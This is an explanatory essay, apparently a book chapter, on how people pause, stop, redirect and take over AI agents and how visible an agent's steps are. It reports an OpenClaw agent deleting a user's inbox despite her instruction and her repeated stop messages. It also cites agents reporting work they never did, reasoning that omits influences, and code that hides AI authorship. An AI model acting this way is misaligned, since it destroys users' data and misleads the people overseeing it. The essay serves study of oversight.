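A checkpoint only covers a moment that somebody planned for. Suppose the museum agent is halfway through the booking when the user's sister writes that she can't make that Saturday. The user can *pause* the agent, which then keeps its place and can carry on later, or *stop* it, which ends the run. She can *redirect* it by sending a new instruction ("make it the following Saturday") while it keeps working, or *take over* and fill in the booking form herself. If the agent has already bought the tickets, she can try to *undo* the purchase by asking for a refund.

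These interventions have different effects on an action already under way, and each requires her to know something different.

| Intervention | What happens to the action under way | What the user needs to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | It usually finishes, and the agent starts no new one | Whether anything will expire while the agent waits |
| Stop | It ends if the program can interrupt it, and otherwise finishes | Where the stop control is and whether it reaches everything the agent has started |
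| Redirect | It usually finishes, and the correction affects later actions | What the agent has got wrong |
| Take over | It has to end first, or the user and the agent will both be acting | The state of the task and the limits that still apply |
| Undo | It has already taken effect | What the agent changed, and which changes can be reversed |

Pausing suits a user who only suspects something is wrong, because if she is mistaken, she loses a little time and, at worst, the 11 o'clock slot. Stopping requires the least understanding of the task, but it can leave an action half done. If she stops the agent just after it pressed "pay", its record may end before the museum's confirmation page loads. She then has to check with the museum or her bank whether the payment went through before anyone tries to book again.

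### When a correction takes effect

An agent may not act on a redirecting message until it has finished actions the user wanted to stop. OpenClaw is an agent that people can run on their own computer and instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. According to *Steering queue*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, an ordinary new message does not interrupt an action that is already running. When the model asks for several actions at once and the program runs them one after another, it checks for new messages before each action after the first. If it finds one, it skips the actions it hasn't started. If the program runs the actions in parallel, it starts them all together, and the message waits until they have all finished.

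Suppose the user writes "wrong Saturday" just after the model has output a payment request and just before the program carries it out. The program still makes the payment, and the model receives the correction afterwards. GitHub's *Steering and queueing* describes a similar limit in another product, where corrections are "best-effort" and any that miss the current turn wait until the next one.

OpenClaw's control panel has a "Send now" link that can interrupt some running tools without ending the run, but commands the agent started in the background continue. To end the run, the user needs a separate stop command, which reports whether it worked. If she asks the agent to stop in an ordinary message, she gets no such confirmation, and the message may not have reached the running agent even if the chat window shows it as sent.

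By default, anyone OpenClaw admits to a shared conversation can steer a run that another user started, and the run keeps that user's permissions. If a user's husband writes "get the annual pass instead" in the family chat, the agent could act on his message with her card. The system's operator can switch this off.

### The OpenClaw inbox case

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, used the AI agent OpenClaw to sort her email. Willison (2026) reproduced her account on his blog with a screenshot of the chat. Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it worked well, before using it on her real one. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

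The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program replaces the older part of a long session with a summary to make room. The summary left out her instruction.

The agent then started deleting emails. One of its commands, labelled the "nuclear option" in a comment, was to trash everything in the inbox from before 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it, "like I was defusing a bomb", as she put it. She later called the episode a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*.

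Yue had stated a limit, but nothing enforced it. Her instruction was part of the text the model used to choose its next action, and once that instruction was gone, the agent could delete whatever it had access to. Limits disappeared in a similar way from the handover notes that Sun and colleagues studied, although Yue's agent was handing the task over to itself. An enforced limit works outside the model, so compaction can't remove it. For example, the email account might let the agent read messages but not delete them, or the program might hold every deletion until Yue approved it.

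Enforcement has its own drawbacks. An agent that can't delete anything is not much use for clearing an inbox, even after its owner has agreed to the list. A program can also enforce only rules it can check, such as "no deletions", so a rule like "nothing my sister would mind" still depends on the model's judgement. Yue's instruction was therefore reasonable, but it lacked a second safeguard. The trial on the small inbox couldn't have revealed the problem, because that inbox never triggered compaction.

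The stop failed for a separate reason. OpenClaw seems to have treated Yue's messages as ordinary conversation. Within days, OpenClaw (2026) released a test version with a longer list of phrases that end a run, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", both of which Yue had typed. The release notes don't mention her, so the connection is an inference. The earlier version already had a shorter list, which suggests that some other wording would have worked and that she hadn't happened to use it.

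OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now also lists "stop don't do anything" as a stop phrase. The phrase has to be the whole message, so "stop, you're deleting my email" would probably still go to the agent as a correction. To end a background process, the user has to ask the agent to run a separate command, which is awkward if she is trying to stop the agent because it isn't following instructions.

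A stop control also has to work from wherever the person is. Yue could reach her agent from her phone but had to go to another room to stop it, and a user on a train can't get to the machine at all. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI's cloud browser, which ChatGPT operates on a remote computer, keeps working after the user closes her laptop or turns off her phone. With a cloud agent like this, the user's husband could no longer stop the museum booking by closing a program at home. They would both need a stop button in an app they can reach, and a clear sign that it had worked.

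### Undoing what the agent has done

Stopping the agent doesn't bring back the emails it has already deleted. How much a user can undo depends first on what the agent did. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 agent actions taken through the company's public programming interface and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's model Claude classified each action from its context. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where developers often keep earlier versions of their files.

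The low percentage is less reassuring for a single task. If the museum agent takes forty actions and one of them is a non-refundable payment, the user loses the price of four tickets even though 97.5% of the agent's actions are harmless.

A reversible action can still take work to undo. If an agent has moved emails to a trash folder, the user can restore them, but she has to tell the agent's deletions from her own. She also has to stop the agent first, because if it is still trying to clear out old mail, it may delete the restored messages again.

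Some actions have wider effects. Suppose an agent bought tickets for the wrong Saturday, moved a dentist's appointment to make room and invited the user's uncle. The user can get a refund for the tickets, but the dentist may have given the old slot to someone else. Her uncle has already read the invitation, so she can only write to him again and apologise. She needs a list of everything the agent changed, including what it did to prepare for the step that went wrong.

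### Taking over a browser

Taking over is fairly simple when the agent uses the same tools as a person. Computer-using agents work from images of the screen and act by clicking, typing and scrolling, so a user can continue from the page where the agent stopped. OpenAI released an early consumer version, Operator, as a research preview in January 2025. Users could take control of its remote browser at any point, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025). OpenAI also trained the agent to ask them to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, and to hand back control when it got stuck.

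OpenAI's Operator took no screenshots of what the user entered during a takeover. OpenAI said Operator should ask for approval before significant actions, such as submitting an order. On email and financial sites, Operator required the user to supervise it closely, and a separate model monitored the work and could pause the task if something looked suspicious. In July 2025, OpenAI moved these abilities into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent.

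OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* described a wider choice of interventions. The user could redirect the agent without losing its progress, pause it, ask for a progress summary, or stop it and keep the partial results. An accurate summary gives her some of the information she needs before taking over.

Handing control back to the agent is less certain. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* says that the agent tries to continue from its earlier state once the user returns control. Sometimes it has to re-establish the run or ask her to take over again. The rule against screenshots protects her card number, but it also leaves a gap in the agent's record. Suppose she changes four tickets to five while entering her card details, because the uncle has decided to come. When the agent resumes, it sees five tickets on the page and has no record of why. It might change the number back to four. A person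 who hands a task back should therefore leave the agent the same sort of note that she would expect from it.

According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the newer cloud browser asks for confirmation before an action that is hard to undo or that creates a financial or legal commitment. It is designed to stop and return the page to the user if a website requires a step it doesn't support. In a later version, OpenAI advises her to stop the task if ChatGPT opens the wrong site or uses incorrect information. This advice is sound, but she can follow it only while she is watching, and part of the product's appeal is that it works while her phone is off.

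### Out of the loop

A person may not be ready to use a control well even when it works. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave this problem its usual name in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that supplies recommendations or decisions, and then made the program fail. Poor awareness of the situation accompanied slower decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the shift from working on the problem to passively receiving answers. The effect depended considerably on how much control people had kept over the decisions.

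This adds a controlled experiment to the cockpit incidents Norman described, and it suggests a somewhat different remedy. Norman asked for better feedback from the machine. If passivity is the main problem, a user who watches every step of a booking may still be slow to take over, because she hasn't had to make any decisions.

Driving researchers have studied the same problem by measuring takeover time, the interval between a car's request for help and the driver's response. Zhang and colleagues combined the results of 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019). Drivers responded sooner in more urgent situations, and later if they had been holding a device or doing something else that made them look away from the road. A fast response isn't necessarily a good one, since a driver can grab the wheel before she understands what is in front of her.

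### How drivers explain handovers

Laboratory measurements don't capture how drivers interpret a handover afterwards. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (Perry and Ammari, 2026) reports interviews with 16 American drivers, 12 of them Tesla drivers, who had owned a car with advanced driver assistance for at least six months. The cars could steer and control their speed, but the drivers had to watch the road or be ready to resume control.

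Some drivers found handovers predictable. One said the car had only handed over control when it lacked the right input. Others found them frightening. A man who drove on back roads described sharp bends where the system disengaged because it couldn't "see" around the corner, so an inattentive driver could in theory go off a cliff. Another driver's system switched itself off in heavy traffic on a six-lane highway.

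Many handovers were accidental. Drivers took control when they tapped the brake by reflex or flinched and gripped the wheel. The car required some pressure on the wheel to confirm that the driver was there, so one man rested his elbow on the armrest to keep the pressure steady without taking over.

The drivers had worked out explanations for what their cars did. They thought that crowded streets overwhelmed the system, or that it needed regular input and faltered on empty roads in Montana. Such theories led one driver to avoid using the system on busy tourist streets. But the drivers couldn't explain some behaviour, especially "phantom braking", when a car slows sharply for no visible reason. They also had few ways to check their theories. Only one could share her car's logs with the researchers, because California's privacy law gave her the right to request them.

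The interviews are therefore good evidence of what these drivers believed, but not of why the cars disengaged. A driver's theory can be wrong about the mechanism and still help if it correctly predicts where trouble will occur, but one that predicts badly could lead the driver to relax where trouble is likely.

### What carries over to software

A driver who suddenly gets the wheel back on a bend has seconds to act, but a museum agent that needs a password can leave the page open until the evening. The user has this extra time only when the agent hands over control and waits. Yue had to take control from an agent that was still deleting her email, so she could lose more of it every minute.

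Someone taking over from a software agent usually has more to reconstruct than a driver taking over from an automated car. The driver can see most of what she needs, including the bend, the other cars and her own speed, and she doesn't have to know why the car changed lanes two miles back. A half-filled booking page doesn't show how the agent arrived at it. Takeover time, as driving researchers define it, would therefore be a poor measure for software, because a user can start typing within two seconds and still be mistaken about what has happened.

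The accidental takeovers show a tradeoff in the design of stop controls. A brake pedal works immediately from the driver's seat and doesn't require the car to interpret a sentence, but the driver can switch the system off by accident. OpenClaw makes the opposite tradeoff by requiring the stop phrase to be the whole message. "Please stop by the bakery website too" won't end a run, but neither will a panicked message in the wrong words. For most office tasks, a pause that triggers too easily seems better than one that is too hard to trigger, since the agent can resume and the user has lost only a minute. Payments are an exception, because an interruption halfway through may leave the user unsure whether the payment went through.

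### How often people intervene

Anthropic's usage study provides the most evidence on what people do. Besides the actions described above, it covers the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can switch to full automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

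More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic counts a turn from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

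The two trends fit that account, but there are other possible explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more input, and that some of the change may come from people adjusting the default settings. People who disliked the agent may also have given up long before their 750th session, leaving a group that was never typical. A count of interruptions also doesn't measure the mistakes that nobody noticed.

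In 32% of interruptions, people wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, they had received enough help to continue alone, and in 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves. So at least 14% of interruptions were something like a takeover, and these users weren't necessarily dissatisfied with the work.

On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches, while requests for approval made up 11%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but concedes that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. When an agent should ask depends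 on the stakes as well as its uncertainty, and these counts don't measure the stakes.

Users often have little time to intervene, since the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before falling somewhat. A user who returns after a 45-minute turn has much more to catch up on.

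Anthropic concludes that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that it matters more whether people can intervene when they need to. Anthropic sells the agent and has an interest in fewer prompts, but the argument doesn't depend on that. The argument is weaker outside programming. Programmers can run tests to check whether code works, as Anthropic acknowledges, but most people who hand over their correspondence have no equivalent. Yue was watching and ready to intervene, as Anthropic recommends, but her attempt to stop the agent failed.

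### The effort of deciding who controls

Deciding when to take control takes effort. *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) studied this decision using a form of chess in which two partners share each move. One, the "brain", names a type of piece, and the other, the "hand", decides where to move it. Eight members of a chess club each played a full game with an AI partner of intermediate strength, choosing their role at every turn.

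The researchers analysed 381 of these choices, 133 of which were switches from the previous role. Players switched in slightly more fragile positions, where a single move matters more, and their gaze wandered more widely over the board before they switched. Interviews suggested that players tended to let the AI pick the piece when they had too many options, and picked it themselves when they wanted to protect something valuable. Several changed their minds about the AI during the game after it played well or badly.

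Moves after a switch lost an average of about 43 centipawns (hundredths of the value of a pawn), compared with 33 when the player kept the same role. This doesn't show that switching caused the worse moves, because players switched in harder positions. Players also described deciding whether to switch as tiring, since they had to assess the board and then imagine how the turn would go under each arrangement.

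Nargund and colleagues then trained a model to predict switches from gaze, facial expression and the state of the game, and it was 64.7% accurate. About 65% of the choices were not switches, so a program that always predicted "no switch" might have done nearly as well. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, though, because the model made a prediction every second. On this evidence, an agent that tried to guess from someone's face when she wanted control would often be wrong. A visible button is more dependable, even though she has to decide when to press it.

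### Working alongside a running agent

A person and an agent can work on a shared document or drawing at the same time, without taking turns. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, first watched 10 professional designers use an agent that built web pages step by step in the design program Figma. The designers could see its progress and often wanted to intervene, but the agent couldn't distinguish their changes from its own, and it sometimes reversed them. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening.

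The researchers then built a second agent, CLEO, which records who made each change and revises its plan when the user's edits conflict with the plan or suggest a new direction. Twelve designers used it for two tasks and reviewed recordings of their work with the researchers in a second session. The designers worked at the same time as the agent in 33.73% of the 255 turns, gave it new spoken instructions in 26.67% and stopped it in only 7.06%. They watched without intervening for at least part of 70.2% of turns and left it alone for at least part of 69.41%. These categories overlap because a designer could do several of these things in one turn.

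Designers working at the same time as an agent sometimes took over part of its work. They might complete a step the agent hadn't reached yet, or copy its unfinished page and develop the copy while the agent continued with the original. Some edited an element to show the agent what they wanted, because spacing and alignment are easier to adjust than to describe. Designers often stepped in when nothing had gone wrong, because seeing a half-finished page gave them ideas or made them want to work on the details.

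Designers tended to stop the agent when they didn't know how to correct it, or when they thought it couldn't do the task whatever they told it. Those who didn't yet know what the agent was capable of often kept watching after they noticed a problem, to see how it would do. Others noticed problems but didn't step in, because they were busy with their own work and found correcting the agent too much trouble. A user who doesn't intervene may be satisfied, curious or busy, so an agent shouldn't treat her silence as approval.

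Son and colleagues studied a small group over a short period, and overlapping work is unusually safe on a design canvas, since an extra copy of an unfinished page does no harm. Some overlap is also safe in planning the museum visit. If the user phones her sister while the agent is looking up trains, an agent like CLEO could drop "email the sister" from its plan, provided that somebody records the call where the agent can find it. But if the user and the agent each complete a copy of the booking form and pay, the family ends up with eight tickets.

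## Unseen and disclosed actions

The user can avoid paying twice only if she can find out that the agent is also at the payment page. Whether she can depends on how the agent's designers have answered five questions about visibility:

- *Who can see the agent's work?* The user may have a full list of steps while the museum's staff see what looks like an ordinary visitor to their website. The company that runs the agent may keep records that neither of them can open.
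- *When can they see it?* A plan shows the intended steps beforehand, a live view shows them as they happen, and a log shows them afterwards.
- *In what detail?* "Checked your email" and "opened 14 messages from your sister" could describe the same action.
- *By default or on request?* A user who has to press a key to see the steps must first suspect that they are worth seeing.
- *From what source?* The program that runs the agent can record each action, or the model can describe its work in its own words.

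Four common designs answer these questions differently.

| Design | Who sees it | When | Detail | Default or request | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background agent that returns a result | User | After | The outcome only | Default | Mostly the agent's own account |
| Live view | User, while watching | During | Everything on the screen, but no reasons | Either | The screen the agent is using |
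| Step-by-step trace | User | During and after | Each action, often with reasons | Either | The program for actions, the model for reasons |
| Log kept for later | User, operator or investigator | After | Up to every action and its result | Request | The program |

A live view is very detailed, but the user can easily miss a mistake, such as the agent picking the wrong Saturday, if they aren't watching when it happens. A log can record every action and still reach the user too late to stop a payment. Many products combine several designs, for example by returning a short result and keeping a log of the actions that produced it.

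Making work visible to one more person can also expose somebody else's private information. If the user shares the trace with her husband so that he can follow the booking, he can also read the email in which her sister complains about him.

### Records and accounts

At the end of the museum task, the user might see "Email sent to 5 recipients, 10:42" and "I've told everyone about the visit" in the same window. The program produced the first line, a system record, when it sent the email. The model wrote the second as the agent's account of its own work. If six relatives were supposed to hear about the visit, only the first line is accurate.

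*Agents of Chaos* describes several cases in which agents reported that they had completed a task, but the state of the computer contradicted their reports.

System records can be incomplete, as with the payment the user interrupted halfway, and bugs can affect what a program displays. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed fixes for two such bugs in Claude Code. A progress indicator had overstated how many times an agent had used its tools, and the program had silently discarded command output on some Windows set-ups. For a payment, the bank statement is better evidence than anything in the agent's window because neither the agent nor its developer produced it.

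A system record also doesn't show why the agent chose one Saturday over another. The user needs the model's stated reasoning for that, the text it generates before it answers or acts. In 2025 Anthropic tested how complete this text is by giving models hints to the answers to questions, checking that the models had used the hints, and counting how often the reasoning mentioned them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. A programmer quoted these figures on the discussion site Hacker News, in reply to a post by Boris Cherny (bcherny), who leads Claude Code.

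Both models are old, and the test had them answer questions rather than carry out tasks, so the percentages can't be applied to current agents. Failing to mention a hint is also different from making a false statement. But the result means a user can't learn much from what the reasoning leaves out. If the agent never mentions the ticket price, for example, the price may still have influenced its choice.

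Programmers on Hacker News reported that Claude's written reasoning did not always match its actions. One had often seen it write confusing, off-track reasoning and then take the right action. Another had seen it list the things it needed to look up and then not look them up. Others still found the reasoning useful. One ran a separate program that interrupted his agents whenever certain phrases appeared in their reasoning, including the word "pragmatic", because in his experience a poor fix followed. These anecdotes are compatible because a phrase can predict a bad action without being the reason for it, as with the drivers' theories about their cars.

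### Reasons for hiding steps and for showing them

If a developer shows the whole system record and lets users ignore what they don't need, users could easily miss an important line, such as one about a non-refundable payment in a list of forty actions. Someone who runs several agents at once can't read every line from all of them, and may have delegated so that she could do several things at once. Disclosure can also take time. Cherny wrote that hiding Claude Code's reasoning reduces delay because the system no longer has to summarize it for display.

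Agents also need less supervision than they once did. In an interview that Willison published in July 2026, Cat Wu, Claude Code's head of product, recalled that in the tool's early days she had to monitor everything it tried to do. She read every permission prompt very carefully and often refused.

Even as agents improve, their steps can remain just as worth seeing, because people give better agents longer tasks. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from one step in 100 to one in 1,000, while its tasks grow from 40 steps to 400. The expected number of mistakes per task is still 0.4, and the user has ten times as much text to search for them.

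There are at least four reasons to disclose steps, each calling for a different kind of disclosure. *Early correction* requires a few details at the start, when there is little work to redo. *Security* requires the user to notice unusual events, such as an agent sending personal data to an unfamiliar website. Users can easily miss such events in a full trace, so a targeted notice may work better. In November 2026, for instance, Anthropic (2026) added a check to Claude Code that prompts the user before certain actions send their account email address over the network.

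*Learning* from an agent requires seeing its reasons as well as its actions. One programmer said that while reading Claude's reasoning he often realised he had left an instruction out of his request. An *audit*, a later investigation of what happened, requires a complete record, but nobody has to look at it until something goes wrong. A developer can therefore hide most steps from the screen without weakening an audit if the program still records them. Whether people who see the steps catch more errors is a separate question that needs experiments.

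### The "Read 3 files" dispute

Programmers argued over these differences in February 2026. Claude Code used to list each file the agent read, with the number of lines. Version 2.1.20, released on 27 January, replaced the list with a summary such as "Read 3 files" and moved the file names behind a keyboard shortcut (Sawers, 2026, *Claude Code hid file-access data*). Anthropic didn't announce this in the release notes, which mention only that the summary lines would now use the present tense during the work and the past tense afterwards.

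A developer who writes as Yoshi objected in a blog post titled *Claude Code is Being Dumbed Down*, and a long argument followed on Hacker News. One user said that seeing the file names had helped him countless times to interrupt the agent and give it more context. A chief technology officer said that in a large business, files containing the word "payment" may belong to quite different parts of the system, and the agent could easily start in the wrong one. He wanted to know what Claude was reading "in the first 3 seconds", before he switched to another task.

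Several people asked what anyone could do with a number alone. One said the program might as well show a spinner, the small animation that means work is under way.

A blind user who runs technology at an accessibility company raised a more serious objection in the same thread. Sighted people can skim past output they don't need, but a screen reader speaks every line in order. The user said the old list of file names had been a usable middle ground, and the choice was now between no information and a stream of reasoning, transcripts and file contents.

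Cherny replied that when Claude Code first came out, the model could run unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, but now it often ran for minutes, hours or days. The resulting output could overwhelm people, especially in a terminal, a text window with little room and a single font size. His team wanted to show the most relevant information first and leave the rest available on request. Anthropic's staff had used the new display for over a month, and he said most users preferred it.

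He also changed the product during the argument. Claude Code already had a "verbose" mode that showed everything. The team cut it back so that it restored only the file names, and users needed another shortcut to see the reasoning and other output. Many critics kept rejecting verbose mode, some apparently because they knew only the old version. Cherny agreed that the team should probably have renamed it.

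Cherny's argument about overload is a good one against showing everything by default, but much weaker against showing three file names, which take up very little space. The summary kept the number of files, which is of little use to a programmer, and dropped the more useful names. Cherny gave no figures for what most users preferred, and people who complain on Hacker News aren't a representative sample, but the screen-reader user's complaint doesn't depend on what the majority preferred.

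Claude Code still saved a log of each session on the user's computer, and within days a developer had built a free program, claude-devtools, that reads those logs and reconstructs the file reads, searches and edits. This helps someone who wants to study a session, but it is less convenient for the technology officer, who would have to watch a second program to get his three seconds of reassurance.

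### What Anthropic changed afterwards

On 17 February Anthropic began showing the current file or search pattern beneath the summary while the agent is working. This addresses part of the complaint about early correction, but only for people who are watching. According to *Show File in Collapsed Read*, a page for an unofficial patch, the names disappear once the line collapses. The patch keeps up to three of them visible. All Things How reports that in April Anthropic added an optional "focus view", which shows only the user's request, one line about the tools and the final response.

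In the spring, Cherny confirmed that Claude Code now hid the model's reasoning by default because, he said, most people don't look at it. Users can turn on summaries of the reasoning in the settings. But he added that while the reasoning is hidden, it isn't saved in the transcripts on the user's computer either. A programmer who later doubts the agent's work can therefore look up which files it read, but not its reasoning before it edited them. By March, Claude Code had also stopped writing technical debug logs unless the user asked for them.

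Some commenters suspected that another motive was to stop competitors from training their own models on Claude's reasoning. Cherny's post doesn't mention this. Whatever the motive, a user who later wants to see a hidden step can do so only if it was recorded.

Other changes made more of the work visible. Claude Code can start other agents, called subagents, and hand them parts of a job. Until November 2026, the main window showed nothing when the automatic check on a subagent's action returned no answer. Anthropic then added a notice. Three days later it added a row listing the subagents that had finished earlier in the session, so that users can reopen them.

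### When people want to see the steps

Programmers who argue about file names are more interested than most people in how their tools work. For *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, four Apple researchers studied people doing more ordinary tasks. 9to5Mac summarises the paper in *Apple study looks into how people expect to interact with AI agents*. The researchers first compiled a catalogue of 55 design features by reviewing nine existing agents and consulting eight designers, engineers and researchers.

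They then asked 20 people with experience of using agents to rent a holiday home or shop online through a chat window. The "agent" was a researcher in the next room who moved the mouse and typed. Participants could watch the screen live and press a button to interrupt the work. The researcher sometimes deliberately got stuck or picked something other than what the participant had asked for.

Participants wanted to see what the agent was doing, but they didn't want to manage every step, because then they might as well have done the task themselves. They wanted more explanations, intermediate steps and pauses when the website was unfamiliar, even if little was at stake. They also wanted more control over purchases, changes to account or payment details, and messages to other people. They lost trust quickly when the agent made an assumption without mentioning it, for example by choosing between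 ambiguous options on a page.

A trace that lists every click may not show what the agent assumed. A user who reads "Selected 11:00" can see what the agent did, but not that 2 o'clock was also free and that the agent was guessing. She would learn more from the line "You didn't give a time, so I chose the morning" than from the other 39 steps.

The study was small, and the planted mistakes gave participants good reason to want to see more. It also recorded what people said they wanted to see, which may differ from what they would read after many bookings.

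If the right amount of detail depends on the person and the moment, an agent could adjust it automatically. *Designing AI agents that know when to step back* describes a prototype that does this through what its designers call responsive salience, where "salience" means how prominent the AI is in what the user sees. A second agent monitors the task's complexity and apparent risk, and how comfortable the user seems. For a beginner, or for work with sensitive data, it adds explanations and approval steps. The system may notify the user of the change, and she can override it. Once confidence recovers or the task ends, the settings quietly return to normal.

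Early testers disagreed about the most visible setting. One felt "visually fatigued" by the amount of communication, while another liked getting ideas for what to ask next. A third wanted to see the plan beforehand but found it annoying to approve everything. The article quotes these reactions but gives no measurements.

Several testers didn't notice the adjustments until the designers pointed them out. The article takes this as a sign that a well-calibrated system feels seamless, but it could also be a warning. Someone used to an explanation before each booking may assume that a missing one means there is nothing to explain, when in fact the monitoring agent has decided that she looks comfortable. Comfort is also a poor guide to risk, because a user may feel relaxed about a payment that the agent is about to get wrong. It seems reasonable for the system to adjust how much detail it shows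 for routine steps, but it should always show payments and messages.

### Agents that run on a schedule

Some agents act on a schedule, without waiting for a new request. In March 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Code a command that repeats an instruction at a chosen interval, for example to check every five minutes whether a new version of a website is live. The company has since added scheduled tasks that run in the cloud. A museum agent of this kind might check every morning for a cancelled slot on a sold-out Saturday.

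With an ordinary task, the user knows roughly when to expect a result, but a scheduled agent can stay silent for a week because it found no slots, because the museum's page failed to load, or because the schedule ended. The last is a practical concern. In November 2026, Anthropic changed one type of repeating task so that it ends if a run finishes without scheduling the next, and added a note in cloud sessions that a timer stops when its temporary computer shuts down. A brief report after every run ("checked at 8:00, no slots") would let the user tell these cases apart, but a user who gets one every day will probably stop reading them. A weekly summary plus an immediate notice of any failure would be less of a burden.

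A scheduled agent may also keep access that the user has forgotten about. Claude Code now warns users when a new scheduled task in the cloud receives connections to other services that the user didn't request, and explains how to remove those connections. The warning appears when the user creates the task, and they may not think about the task again for months.

### What outsiders can see

The people an agent deals with also have an interest in knowing what it does. The museum may want to know whether software is reserving its free slots in bulk, and the uncle may care whether his niece wrote the invitation herself. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) set out much of the vocabulary for this and proposed three measures. Agent identifiers would show which agent is involved in an interaction, activity logs would record some of its inputs and outputs, and real-time monitoring would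 flag problems as they arise. The paper also considered the risk that the logs could expose users' private affairs and give more power to the companies that hold them.

On the web, the usual identifier is a user-agent string, a short text that a browser or other program sends with each request to identify itself. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry records that Anthropic documents three such strings for its web activity, including "Claude-User". Such a string helps a site recognise agents whose developers want them recognised, but any other program can send the same text. Anthropic doesn't publish fixed network addresses for its strings, so a museum that receives "Claude-User" can't use the address to check that the request came from Claude.

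The entry also records that users can see a list of tasks in progress and a summary of the agent's reasoning. Anthropic has since hidden the reasoning by default, which made this part out of date, so anyone relying on the index needs to check the date. Across the whole index, Staufer and colleagues found that most developers share little about safety, evaluations or effects on society.

A product can also identify itself in one setting and not in another. After Anthropic accidentally leaked about 512,000 lines of code on 31 March 2026, Scientific American reported that developers had found instructions in Claude Code to remove Anthropic's names, including "Claude Code", from work in public software repositories. The work would then look as if a person had written all of it. The leaked code doesn't show how often these instructions ran or for whom. But the volunteers who maintain public software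 may well want to know when an agent wrote a contribution, and they can't learn that from the user's own trace, however detailed it is.

### Amazon and Perplexity

A dispute over an undeclared shopping agent has reached the American courts. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Amazon had told Perplexity before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's agents were not welcome. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, identifies the core of the dispute as Perplexity's decision not to use a user-agent string that would have revealed the agent and allowed Amazon to block it.

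Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district judge barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Perplexity argued that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that undermines its advertising and upselling. The order was soon on hold while Perplexity appealed.

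The appeal depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a shopper's address at checkout. Amazon replied that an ordinary browser doesn't navigate the store by itself, and that Perplexity's servers were directing the agent. Of the three powers of control, Amazon's reply concerned the power to choose the next action, which Perplexity's model largely had.

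On 4 August the appeals court sided with Perplexity and cancelled the order. Smith reasoned that the law punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person or a company, and that the Assistant is a tool. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so on the facts before the court, the user accessed the store, with the Assistant's help.

The court decided only whether Amazon was likely enough to win to justify an order before trial. It ruled on access and did not decide whether an agent has to identify itself. The two sides still disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately changed the Assistant's user-agent string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

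On 10 September the appeals court left its ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the lower court, alleging that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted something the company had told the appeals judges. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported the complaint on 21 September, along with Amazon's decision to block Muse, Meta's AI, from its store.

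Agent identifiers are hard to establish as long as sites can use them to turn agents away. If the museum refused every declared agent, only an undeclared one would get the tickets. The museum could reduce the incentive to hide by accepting declared agents on reasonable terms, such as a limit on bookings per household. Amazon has less reason to accept them, because it sells shopping agents of its own.

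## Whether showing the steps helps people catch errors

The main argument for showing an agent's steps is that people can correct a mistake they can see. But first the display has to show the faulty step, and the person has to look at it, understand it, judge it correctly and act in time. Suppose the museum agent picks the Saturday when the user's sister is away. The trace may include the date, but the user might never open it. If she does, she might not realise that the agent had two dates to choose from, or she might assume it had checked with her sister. She might also spot the mistake only after the agent has paid.

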